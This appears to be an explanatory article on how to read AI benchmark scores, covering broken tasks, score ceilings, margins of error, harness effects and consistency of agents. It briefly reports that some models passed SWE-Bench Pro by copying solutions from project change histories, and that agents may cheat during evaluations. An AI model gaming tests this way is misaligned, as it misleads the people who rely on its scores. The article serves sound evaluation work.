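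One possible explanation is that the auditors were too strict. OpenAI called the flawed tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and a strong model may sometimes guess which function name a programmer would have chosen. Another is that the model already knew the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added this parameter at around version 4.1. A model can also find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

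To look for memorised solutions, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each of Mythos Preview's fixes with the original fix and estimate the probability that Mythos had memorised it. Anthropic then removed the suspect tasks, along with any that its older models might have memorised, and scored the models again. At the main filter setting, which removed 8–15% of each benchmark, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement.

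This is good evidence that the new model is better than the old one, but it does not explain how the new model passed tasks whose descriptions lacked the information needed to pass. Anthropic notes that the results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder suspect tasks. A user deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know how many of its 470 passes reflect an ability to solve new problems, and the comparison with an older model does not show that.

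The same warning can appear in answers to individual questions. Land and Bikel counted how often reward models, which score the output of other AI systems, agreed with answer keys that seemed wrong. One model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data overlapped with the test or that its developers tuned it too closely to public benchmarks, but they cannot tell which from the answers alone.

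A system scoring 50% may also have gained passes in these ways, but readers can't tell from the total. If the testers know which tasks are broken, they can check whether the system passed any of them.

### How to find the ceiling

The most direct method is to read the failures. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, did this for samples from 15 older benchmarks on which models already scored highly. They gave every question to several leading models, inspected each one that at least one model got wrong, and corrected wrong keys or removed flawed questions. One arithmetic problem mentioned 14 bags of cookies, but its key gave the number of bags as 2. They removed 352 questions from a set of 600 about pictures, including one about a baby's socks that nobody could answer from the photograph.

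On most of the benchmarks, flawed questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. The remaining failures were real, and on most of the benchmarks no model got everything right even after the repairs. Most of the models failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it" is full of ink, where "it" could be the pen or the coffee. Developers often retire a benchmark when scores reach 90–95% and blame the remaining errors on bad labels. Vendrow and colleagues show that this can hide mistakes on very easy questions, which matter to a user who needs a high success rate.

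Applying this method to the system that passed 100 of 200 tasks means reading its 100 failures. If 80 of the failed tasks are impossible, the ceiling is 60% and the rescaled score is 0.83. If only five are, the ceiling is 97.5% and the rescaled score is 0.51. Reading a sample of the failures takes less time but gives a rougher estimate.

The reader should check some of the passes as well. Correcting only a system's failures can raise its score but never lower it, because undeserved passes stay in the total. Vendrow and colleagues reduced this problem by using several models, since if one model happened to match a wrong answer key, another usually would not. They still call their count of flawed questions a lower bound, because no one reviewed the questions on which every model's answer matched the key.

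It also helps to grade known good answers the same way. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of software projects reviewed both AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified tasks and the original human fixes. If reviewers reject some of the originals, even a perfect fix probably wouldn't always be accepted. The share of originals they accept is therefore a reference point for judging the models' results.

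When many models have taken the same test, a statistical model can pick out the questions worth reading. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In the version that Land and Bikel use, the probability that a model of ability θ gets question i right is

P = gᵢ + (cᵢ − gᵢ) × σ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ))

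Here bᵢ is the question's difficulty, aᵢ is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The question has its own floor gᵢ and ceiling cᵢ, so this is the inverse of the rescaling formula, applied to a single question. A low ceiling means that even an extremely strong model would probably not match the answer key. The key may be wrong, or the question may be ambiguous or too hard for every model so far.

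Land and Bikel looked for wrong answer keys by fitting each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0. The second fit is better when strong models miss the question more often than weak ones, which would be strange if the key were right. They applied this method to 114 models and about 19,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong keys.

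The 95% needs some caution because GPT-5.4 produced the verdicts on those keys by combining the judgements of several strong models. Both the flags and the verdicts depend on strong models' judgements, so the method would miss a question on which those models all make the same mistake. A much simpler check, which anyone who can run ten models could do, is to count how many of the ten best models disagree with the key. It did nearly as well, with 91.5% of its top 200 flags correct.

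### When people disagree about the answer

Relabelling and item response theory work less well when the score depends on people's opinions, because there may be no single correct answer key to restore. Testers then often estimate the ceiling from how well the raters agree with one another, but this agreement is not the same thing as the ceiling.

Suppose two raters answer yes-or-no questions, and each is independently right 80% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A system that is always right would match either rater 80% of the time, so the ceiling is 80% when one rater's answers are the answer key. If the key were instead the majority vote of three such raters, it would be right about 90% of the time, and the ceiling would rise to about 90%.

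With few raters, the estimated ceiling can also depend heavily on the statistical method. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied a collection of texts, most of which had emotion labels from three or four people. With seven emotion categories, different methods put the lowest possible error rate between 26% and 39%, which means a ceiling between 61% and 74%. The same classifier could therefore look close to the ceiling or well below it. Inoshita treats a score above the estimated ceiling as a sign that the estimate is too low, that test labels have leaked, or that the score and the ceiling come from different procedures, rather than as evidence that the classifier is superhuman.

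A recent index puts an estimate of this kind to use. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, set out to measure how well models reason about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof, such as many in philosophy or in planning for advanced AI. The work came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in collaboration with Anthropic. The index runs from 0, for random guessing, to 100, and has three parts:

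- LMCA (60% of the index) tests whether a model can judge arguments. It contains 560 short texts that each take a position, and 1,461 arguments against them. People rated the arguments by a detailed rubric, and the model scores well if its ratings resemble theirs.
- ACCoRD (20%) tests whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. The index uses 567 constraints that the researchers checked by hand, out of nearly 14,000 that a model had generated.
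- DTBench (20%) has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mostly about situations where someone can predict the model's behaviour or where it interacts with copies of itself.

A perfect DTBench score should be 100 or very close to it, and a perfectly consistent model gets 100 on ACCoRD. LMCA is different, because the human ratings contain some noise that no model could predict. From the agreement between expert raters, Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible judge of arguments would score about 85. The ceiling of the whole index is therefore

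0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, with a 95% confidence interval of ± 2.1. The scale already starts at the guessing rate, so g = 0 and the rescaled score is 73.6/91, or 0.81. A model scoring 50 would get 0.55. The ± 2.1 does not include error in the ceiling. If the best possible LMCA score were 80, the index would have a ceiling of 88 and Opus 5 would have a rescaled score of 0.84. If it were 90, the ceiling would be 94 and the rescaled score would be 0.78.

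One person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments. In a validation exercise, four to six people independently rated each of about 50 arguments, then discussed them for seven to eight hours in total. Raters agreed with each other more than people agreed with models, so the ratings don't just reflect one person's taste. But a model that judged some arguments better than the raters did would lose points for it, and a system that scores at the ceiling of 85 is faultless only by these raters' standards.

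ACCoRD doesn't need an answer key, which is useful in a field where nobody has one, but it can only show that answers are wrong, not that they are right. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability that claim A is true and, when asked separately, a 40% probability that A and B are both true. The second can't be more likely than the first, so a user can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing anything about A or B. Cooper and colleagues consider inconsistency on a set of questions a good indicator that people cannot, by default, trust the model's reasoning on that set.

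Consistent answers give much weaker support for trusting a model. A model that answered 50% to both questions would satisfy the constraint while giving the user no information, and a model whose answers all followed from a coherent but mistaken theory of the subject could satisfy every constraint in the set. A high ACCoRD score therefore removes one reason for distrust but doesn't show that the answers are right.

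### Partial credit

A test can also award marks for unfinished work, which changes what 50% means even if every task is sound. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks on a desktop computer, and a typical one takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduces the test, argues that pass-or-fail scoring is too coarse for work this long, because an agent that gets nowhere and one that misses only the last step both receive zero. Each task therefore has an average of about 27 checkpoints, and the agent earns marks for each one that the final state of the computer satisfies.

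A test that gives marks for parts of a task can produce two scores. The partial score is the average share of the marks that the system earns on each task, and the binary score is the share of tasks on which it earns full marks. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports both for two related models. The smaller model had a partial score of 48.4% and a binary score of 18.5%, while the larger had 53.3% and 21.2%. A reader who compared the smaller model's partial score with the larger model's binary score would think the smaller model was more than twice as good, though it is worse on both measures.

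A system with a partial score of 50% could have any binary score from 0% to 50%. It would be 0% if the system half-finished every task, and 50% if it finished half of the tasks and earned nothing on the rest. Long tasks naturally produce a gap between the two scores. If each task had 27 equally weighted checkpoints and a system passed each one 97% of the time, independently of the others, its partial score would be 97%, but it would finish only 44% of the tasks (0.97²⁷).

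The two scores also have different floors. An untouched computer may already satisfy some checkpoints, such as one requiring that certain files remain unchanged, so an agent that does nothing could earn a little partial credit. Running such an agent would show how much credit it gets. The ceiling is the same for both scores, but it can depend on how testers count tasks whose setup fails. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports results on 82 of the 108 tasks and counts one of them as zero because its setup failed, so no system could have scored above 98.8% in that experiment.

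The binary score is usually the right one to compare with a required success rate, because that rate counts only complete successes. The partial score is more useful when a person can finish the work the system left undone, but it doesn't measure how much time that person saves. The smaller Qwen model earned an average of 37% of the marks on the tasks it failed to finish, and the work for the other 63% could take a person five minutes or most of an afternoon.

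## How precise the number is

A system that passed 100 of 200 tasks would probably not pass exactly 100 if tested again. Its score could change with 200 new tasks of the same kind, new attempts at the same tasks, or a different harness. A user who compares 50% with a required success rate needs to know how much the score could change. The margin of error that careful testers publish covers new tasks and new attempts but not the harness, which sometimes affects the score more than either.

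### Standard errors and intervals

Suppose that the tasks are independent of one another and that the system passes each with probability p. A single result, 0 or 1, has variance p(1 − p). The average of n results has a standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the true rate, of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Testers don't know the true rate, p, so they use the measured score in its place. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. If testers drew many fresh sets of tasks and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain p.

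| Passes | Standard error | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of 50 | 7.1 points | ±14 points | 36% to 64% |
| 100 of 200 | 3.5 points | ±7 points | 43% to 57% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3 points | 47% to 53% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. For a test of a given size, the margin is widest at a score of 50%, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. On 200 tasks, the margin is 7 points at a score of 50% and 4 points at 90%.

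For many decisions, ±7 points is precise enough. The whole interval lies above the 17% success rate needed by a person who can check in ten minutes what would take an hour to do, and below the 98% the invoice system needs. The salesperson who needs 50% can't tell from this test whether the system would make or lose money, but the average gain or loss per call would be small. At 43% the system would lose an average of £2.80 per suggestion, and at 57% it would earn the same amount.

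Rescaling a score to the test's real floor and ceiling also widens its margin of error. With four options per question, a score of 50% becomes 0.33 on the rescaled measure, and its margin grows from 0.07 to 0.09.

### New questions and new attempts

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. A score can then vary because the draw might have contained harder questions, or because the system might have answered the same questions differently. Let B be the variance between questions in the system's success rate, and W the average variance between attempts at the same question. With k attempts at each of n questions,

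variance of the score = (B + W/k) / n

More tasks reduce both parts, but more attempts per task reduce only the W part. The specialist, which always passes half of the tasks and never passes the rest, has B = 0.25 and W = 0. The erratic system has B = 0 and W = 0.25. With one attempt per task, both have a margin of ±7 points. With ten, the erratic system's margin falls to about ±2, while the specialist's stays at ±7.

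Miller works through a case between these extremes, in which the success rates on different questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Making four attempts per question instead of one halves the variance, which would reduce the margin on 200 questions from ±6.9 to ±4.9 points. More attempts would reduce it further, but never below ±4.0 points.

Miller advises against trying to steady the score by lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. At a temperature of zero, a model that had been getting a true-or-false question right 60% of the time gets it right every time, and a model that had been getting it right 40% of the time gets it wrong every time. In the evenly spread case, B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, because the variation between attempts has turned into variation between questions, which repeated attempts can't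 reduce.

Agents' scores vary noticeably between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models under two harnesses. Single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

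### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The margin of error may or may not need to include variation between questions, depending on what the score is meant to measure. In the 2026 publication on statistical models mentioned earlier, NIST distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is expected performance on the wider population of similar questions.

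The same score can estimate both benchmark accuracy (accuracy on these particular questions) and generalized accuracy (accuracy on all questions of the same kind), but the margins of error differ. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so the only source of error is variation between attempts at the same question. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin because the estimate also depends on which questions were chosen. For example, with 200 questions, ten attempts at each, and success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the 95% margin is ±1.8 points for benchmark accuracy and ±4.4 points for generalized accuracy.

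NIST compared ways of estimating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy using 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning collection BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite, which has questions in several languages. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, shows the results for GPQA-Diamond. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. For benchmark accuracy, this gave intervals that were much too wide because it included variation from which questions were drawn. For generalized accuracy, it gave valid intervals, and a method that used several attempts per question narrowed them.

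A generalized linear mixed model, a technique that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation, narrowed them further. A simple version works like this:

1. Give each AI system j an ability aⱼ and each question i a difficulty dᵢ, and assume that the probability P of a correct answer follows log(P/(1 − P)) = aⱼ − dᵢ.
2. Treat the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width is unknown. The model is "mixed" because it combines fixed abilities with random difficulties.
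3. Find the abilities and the width that best fit every system's answers to every question.
4. For each system, average P over the whole bell curve, which stands for all the questions that the builders might have written. This average is the generalized accuracy.

Suppose a system has an ability of 1 and the question difficulties have a standard deviation of 2. The system succeeds 73% of the time on a question of average difficulty, but only about 65% of the time over the whole population of questions, because it loses more on the harder questions than it gains on the easier ones.

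The mixed model builds on the item response curve used to search for wrong answer keys, with a floor of 0, a ceiling of 1 and the same slope for every question. It also estimates what the unseen questions are like and separates the variation between questions from the variation between attempts. NIST used that separation to find the contrast between the table problems and the logic problems described earlier. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, according to the difficulty estimates.

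On GPQA-Diamond, the choice of method hardly changed the estimated accuracies, but it did change the intervals around them. The intervals also depended on whether the estimate was of benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which means one model was better at the benchmark's questions, but there was no clear evidence that it would be better at similar questions.

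The mixed model's narrower intervals depend on its assumptions. NIST reports that they work well when the model fits the data, and that evaluators can partly check whether it does. The specialist would not fit the simple version above, because its tasks form two clumps, certain passes and certain failures, rather than a bell curve. A buyer who sees a narrow interval from such a model should ask whether anyone checked the fit.

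Someone deciding whether to rely on a system nearly always needs to know its generalized accuracy, because they will ask questions that were not on the test. Benchmark accuracy is enough if the test includes every task the system will be used for, as when a firm checks that a system still handles the same 50 standard forms.

A score's margin of error applies only to questions like those in the benchmark. A test of 10,000 multiple-choice physics questions could measure a system's accuracy on such questions to within a point, but that margin wouldn't apply to its replies to patients. It wouldn't even apply to all multiple-choice physics questions, because benchmark builders filter their questions instead of drawing them at random from a subject. The margin covers only questions that would have passed the same filter.

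### Related questions

The formula for the standard error assumes that each task provides separate evidence, but many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage. If the system misunderstands the passage, it may get all of them wrong, and ten questions then provide little more evidence than one.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how far results within a group of questions rise and fall together. Using results from Anthropic's models, he found that the correction roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 groups. The increase was 88% on MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in several languages, and 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

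If every group has m tasks, the margin grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. It is 0 when related tasks are no more alike than unrelated ones, and 1 when they always pass or fail together. Suppose that the 200 tasks in the running example are really 20 groups of ten. With ρ = 0.5, the margin grows from ±7 to ±16 points, and with ρ = 0.04, to ±8.

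*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school maths problem into a template and generates many variants of it. A small maths model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide as with 100, so they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

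The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, with a typical ρ of about 0.04. The benchmark's tasks come from 12 software projects, and one of them, the web framework Django, supplies nearly half (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Qiu estimated that 40 tasks from two projects give about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark.

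Clustered standard errors work poorly when there are only a few groups. In Qiu's experiments, intervals based on resampling whole groups covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one. A test drawn from one project contains no information about how projects differ, so for SWE-bench Verified, Qiu took that information from the published results of other systems. Results from ten systems were enough to predict the spread for a typical new system, though not for every one.

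### Small tests

The usual interval also relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation can be bad on a small test. If a system passes 19 of 20 tasks, the formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%. If it passes all 20, the standard error is zero, and the formula implies that the system can never fail.

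In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often such intervals contain the true success rate. They simulated thousands of tests with 3 to 100 questions, drawing the true rates evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for the usual method, each of which takes a line or two of code. The Wilson interval contains the true rates that are compatible with the observed score, whereas the usual method treats the observed score as the truth when estimating the error. The Bayesian interval is calculated by treating every success rate as equally likely at first, then updating on the results. Both give a lower limit of 84% for 20 passes out of 20. The Bayesian method had some advantage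 in the main simulations because the true rates followed exactly the distribution it assumes. When the researchers changed that distribution, it generally still did at least as well as the usual method.

The correction is small for a score near 50%. The Wilson interval for 25 of 50 has a margin of 13.4 points instead of 13.9, and for 100 of 200 the two margins agree to within a tenth of a point. The correction matters for the owner of the invoice system, who needs 98% and will see scores near 100%. If a system files 50 test invoices without a mistake, the Wilson interval still extends down to 93%.

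### Comparing two systems

Suppose a user is choosing between two systems that took the same 200-task test. A passed 100 tasks and B passed 112, a lead of 6 percentage points. If the user knows only the totals, the margin of error on the difference is about ±10 points, so B's lead could easily be luck.

Miller recommends comparing the systems question by question. Questions that are hard for both systems or easy for both don't help the user judge which is better. Subtracting one system's result from the other's on each question cancels this shared difficulty. The technique is old in statistics, and Miller argues for using it routinely with language models.

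Comparing two systems task by task narrows the margin more when they disagree on fewer tasks. If B passes 16 tasks that A fails, and A passes 4 that B fails, the margin on the difference falls to ±4.3 points, and B's lead is statistically significant. If B passes 46 that A fails, and A passes 34 that B fails, the lead is still 6 points, but the margin is ±8.7 and the lead could be luck. These cases look the same in a published table of totals, so the user needs the results for each task. Bowyer and colleagues find that on small tests the usual formula gives intervals that are too narrow for paired comparisons too, and they offer a Bayesian version.

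### A different harness

None of these margins measures how much the score would change under another harness. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI found that these differences were not statistically significant on only 198 questions, and scores varied by about as much when nothing in the setup changed. The wording of the prompt may matter little for a multiple-choice test and a recent model.

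Tests of agents are different because the harness also determines which tools the model has. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold, the part of the harness that runs the agent and gives it tools, moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. By comparison, the margin for a score of 50% on the benchmark's 500 tasks is about ±4 points. Brand and Denain describe a larger gap for an older model, DeepSeek R1-0528, which scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools and 57.6% in DeepSeek's own report, which used a different scaffold. They found that some models often failed to call the tools correctly, and attempts that went wrong this way counted as failures.

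The choice of scaffold can also change which model looks like the better choice. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports scores for three sizes of GPT-5.4. With a scaffold that offered only a command line, the largest model scored 50.5% and the smallest 37.4%. With Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, they scored 54.7% and 52.1%. A buyer might pay for the larger model after seeing the first pair of scores but not after seeing the second.

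The computers that run a test can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same scaffold and tasks under six settings for memory and processing power, from strict limits to none. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the model would have failed anyway. Beyond that, it let the model use approaches that the tighter limits ruled out, such as installing large software packages, which made the test itself easier.

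The company that hosts a model can affect its score too. Epoch AI ran open models through several hosts and found that some cut answers short or returned errors, which counted as failures in that experiment. One host never received the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI considers the choice of host the largest source of variation for open models. The model developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a customer service test.

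A confidence interval leaves out the effects of the test setup because testers calculate it from how much results vary under one harness. If the harness cuts off every long answer, the score falls, but the passes and failures look just like those of a weaker system. Adding more tasks would only narrow the interval around the lower score. Anthropic therefore describes infrastructure effects as adding to the uncertainty in the usual interval, and advises being sceptical when one agent leads another by less than 3 points, until the testers have documented and matched their setups.

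### The interval for 100 of 200

If the 200 tasks are unrelated, the 95% interval for 100 passes is 43% to 57%. This interval estimates the system's success rate on new tasks of the same kind, with one attempt at each, under the testers' harness. A user who will run the system under the same harness can compare the interval directly with the success rate they need.

Nobody can calculate a 95% interval for a different harness from this one score, but a user can make a rough allowance based on how much other systems' scores have changed between harnesses. For an agent test, adding Epoch AI's 15 points in each direction gives a range of 28% to 72%. This range is not a 95% interval, and the gap for DeepSeek's model shows that larger shifts can happen.

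Even with the wider range, the system is good enough for the user who needs 17% and not good enough for unchecked invoices, which need 98%. The answer changes for the person whose check takes 40 minutes and who needs 67%. The original interval ruled that use out, but the system might be good enough under a better harness. That person could find out by running a sample of the tasks under the harness they intend to use.

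## Which tasks make up the fifty percent

Even a very precise score of 50% doesn't tell a user which tasks the system passes, or whether it would pass the same ones tomorrow. Consider three systems that each succeed 50% of the time on average over the same 200 tasks:

- System A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. It is the specialist described earlier.
- System B, the erratic system, succeeds half of the time on every task.
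- System C always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and succeeds half of the time on the rest.

Running the benchmark a second time would show the difference between them. System A would get the same result as before on all 200 tasks, C on about 167 and B on about 100.

### Success on repeated attempts

The chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds is pass@k, a measure that *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces to a 2021 paper on evaluating code. The chance that all k attempts succeed is pass^k, which comes from tau-bench, the customer service test. If a system succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ, and its attempts are independent,

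pass@k = (1/n) × Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

pass^k = (1/n) × Σᵢ pᵢᵏ

Rabanser and colleagues also measure outcome consistency, the average of (2pᵢ − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the system always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the system passes it half the time. The table gives all three measures, along with the chance that a system passes a task after passing it once and after failing it once.

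| System | pass^8 | pass@8 | Outcome consistency | Next attempt after a pass | Next attempt after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

System A suits recurring work. A firm with 50 standard forms could test A once on each, give A the forms it gets right, and keep doing the others by hand.

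System B suits work where someone can easily recognise a good result. A programmer with dependable automated tests would get a working fix within eight attempts 99.6% of the time. But no group of tasks can safely be left to B unchecked, and its success on a form today is no evidence that it will succeed on the same form tomorrow.

A user of system C needs to know when to stop retrying a failed task. After one failure, the task is twice as likely to be one that C never solves as one that it solves half the time, so the next attempt has a one-in-six chance of success. That chance falls to one in 10 after two failures, one in 18 after three and one in 34 after four. If checking a one-hour task takes ten minutes, the break-even rate worked out earlier is one in six, so a second attempt gains nothing. If an automated test takes two minutes, the break-even rate is one in 30, so it is worth making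 up to four attempts.

Nobody can work out pass^8 from the average score alone. Raising 0.5 to the eighth power gives 0.4%, which is right for B but far too low for A and C. If eight customers each bring a different task, drawn at random from a large collection, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.4% for all three systems. So pass^k matters most to someone who will give the system the same request many times.

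Getting the same answer from several runs of a question also doesn't show that the answer is right. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning with patient records, measures how often all k attempts return the same verdict. This agreement rate is pass^k plus the share of cases in which every attempt returns the same wrong verdict. If system A gave the same wrong answer each time to the questions it can't solve, its agreement rate would be 100 percent, but it would still be wrong on half the questions.

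Testers have to estimate these measures from a limited number of attempts. Suppose they make n attempts at a task and c succeed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the standard estimate of pass@k, which looks at every possible choice of k attempts out of the n and counts the share that contain a success. The matching estimate for pass^k counts the share that contain no failure:

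pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents in simulations, applies this to an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. Only one of the 45 ways to choose eight trials leaves out both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* presents this as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience.

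That reading is too pessimistic if the agent's true success rate is 80%, because its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is then 0.8⁸, or 17%. The estimate jumps from 2% after eight successes to 20% after nine and 100% after ten. It averages 17% over many repetitions, so it works well for a benchmark with many tasks but badly for a single task.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework* adds that pass@k shows what the current system can produce but does not produce consistently, and that pass@k does not predict what the system could do after more training or set an upper limit on it.

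### Reliability compared with accuracy

Engineers who certify aircraft or reactors require repeatable behaviour as well as a good average. In the study that proposes outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues apply the same idea to AI agents. They define twelve metrics in four dimensions:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
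- Robustness covers how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration) and separates its successes from its failures (discrimination).
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm the violations do.

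The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still get a high average.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and tau-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. They used only 26 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. In further runs, they reworded the instructions with typos and abbreviations, changed data formats, and made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%.

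Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over those two years, while overall reliability rose moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, so agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They chose similar kinds of actions on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

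Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA when the researchers reworded the question. Recent models broke fewer rules, though the most common violation was still an incorrect charge or refund.

The flat overall score slightly understates how much has changed. Many models already scored close to the maximum on coping with tool failures and format changes, which make up two-ninths of the overall score, so that part had little room to improve. The low outcome consistency scores are stronger evidence that little has changed, because they had plenty of room to rise.

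Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. System B has a true outcome consistency of 0, but five attempts can't divide evenly. Three passes out of five count as 0.04, four as 0.36 and five as 1, and B would score 0.2 on average. With K runs per task,

measured consistency = true consistency + (1 − true consistency)/K

on average, so five runs would give system C about 0.73 instead of 0.67. The error doesn't change which of two agents is the more consistent, but it shrinks the difference between them by a fifth. A reader can reverse it by multiplying the published figure by 5, subtracting 1 and dividing by 4.

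The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and uses an AI model to judge safety violations. Rabanser and colleagues warn that other scaffolds could give quite different results. They also note that running agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they would be at the temperature that gives the best accuracy.

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in a way that matters. If one always fails the same identifiable tasks, its users can put safeguards around those tasks, but they can't do this if the failures move around. Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on higher accuracy to solve this problem, because accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect. They add that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks.

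The arithmetic partly supports each side. If the average score is s, outcome consistency can't be lower than (2s − 1)². At a score of 98% it is at least 0.92, so a highly accurate system must also be consistent. At 90% the minimum is 0.64, and at 50% it is 0, so knowing that a system is right half the time gives no information about its consistency.

High consistency isn't always good. Some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions than on its easier ones, probably because they failed the hardest ones every time. Someone who wants ideas for a product name would rather have a system that gives different answers each time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that such users leave consistency out of their assessment.

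### METR's time horizon

Difficulty is one of the main things that separates the tasks a system passes from those it fails. METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person, which is the basis of its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate. If it has no reliable times for a task, METR relies on estimates.
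2. An AI agent attempts each task several times. METR reviews runs in which the agent may have cheated.
3. METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success P on a task that takes a person time t: P = σ(β(log h − log t)). Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% time horizon is h, because at t = h the formula gives σ(0), which is 50%.

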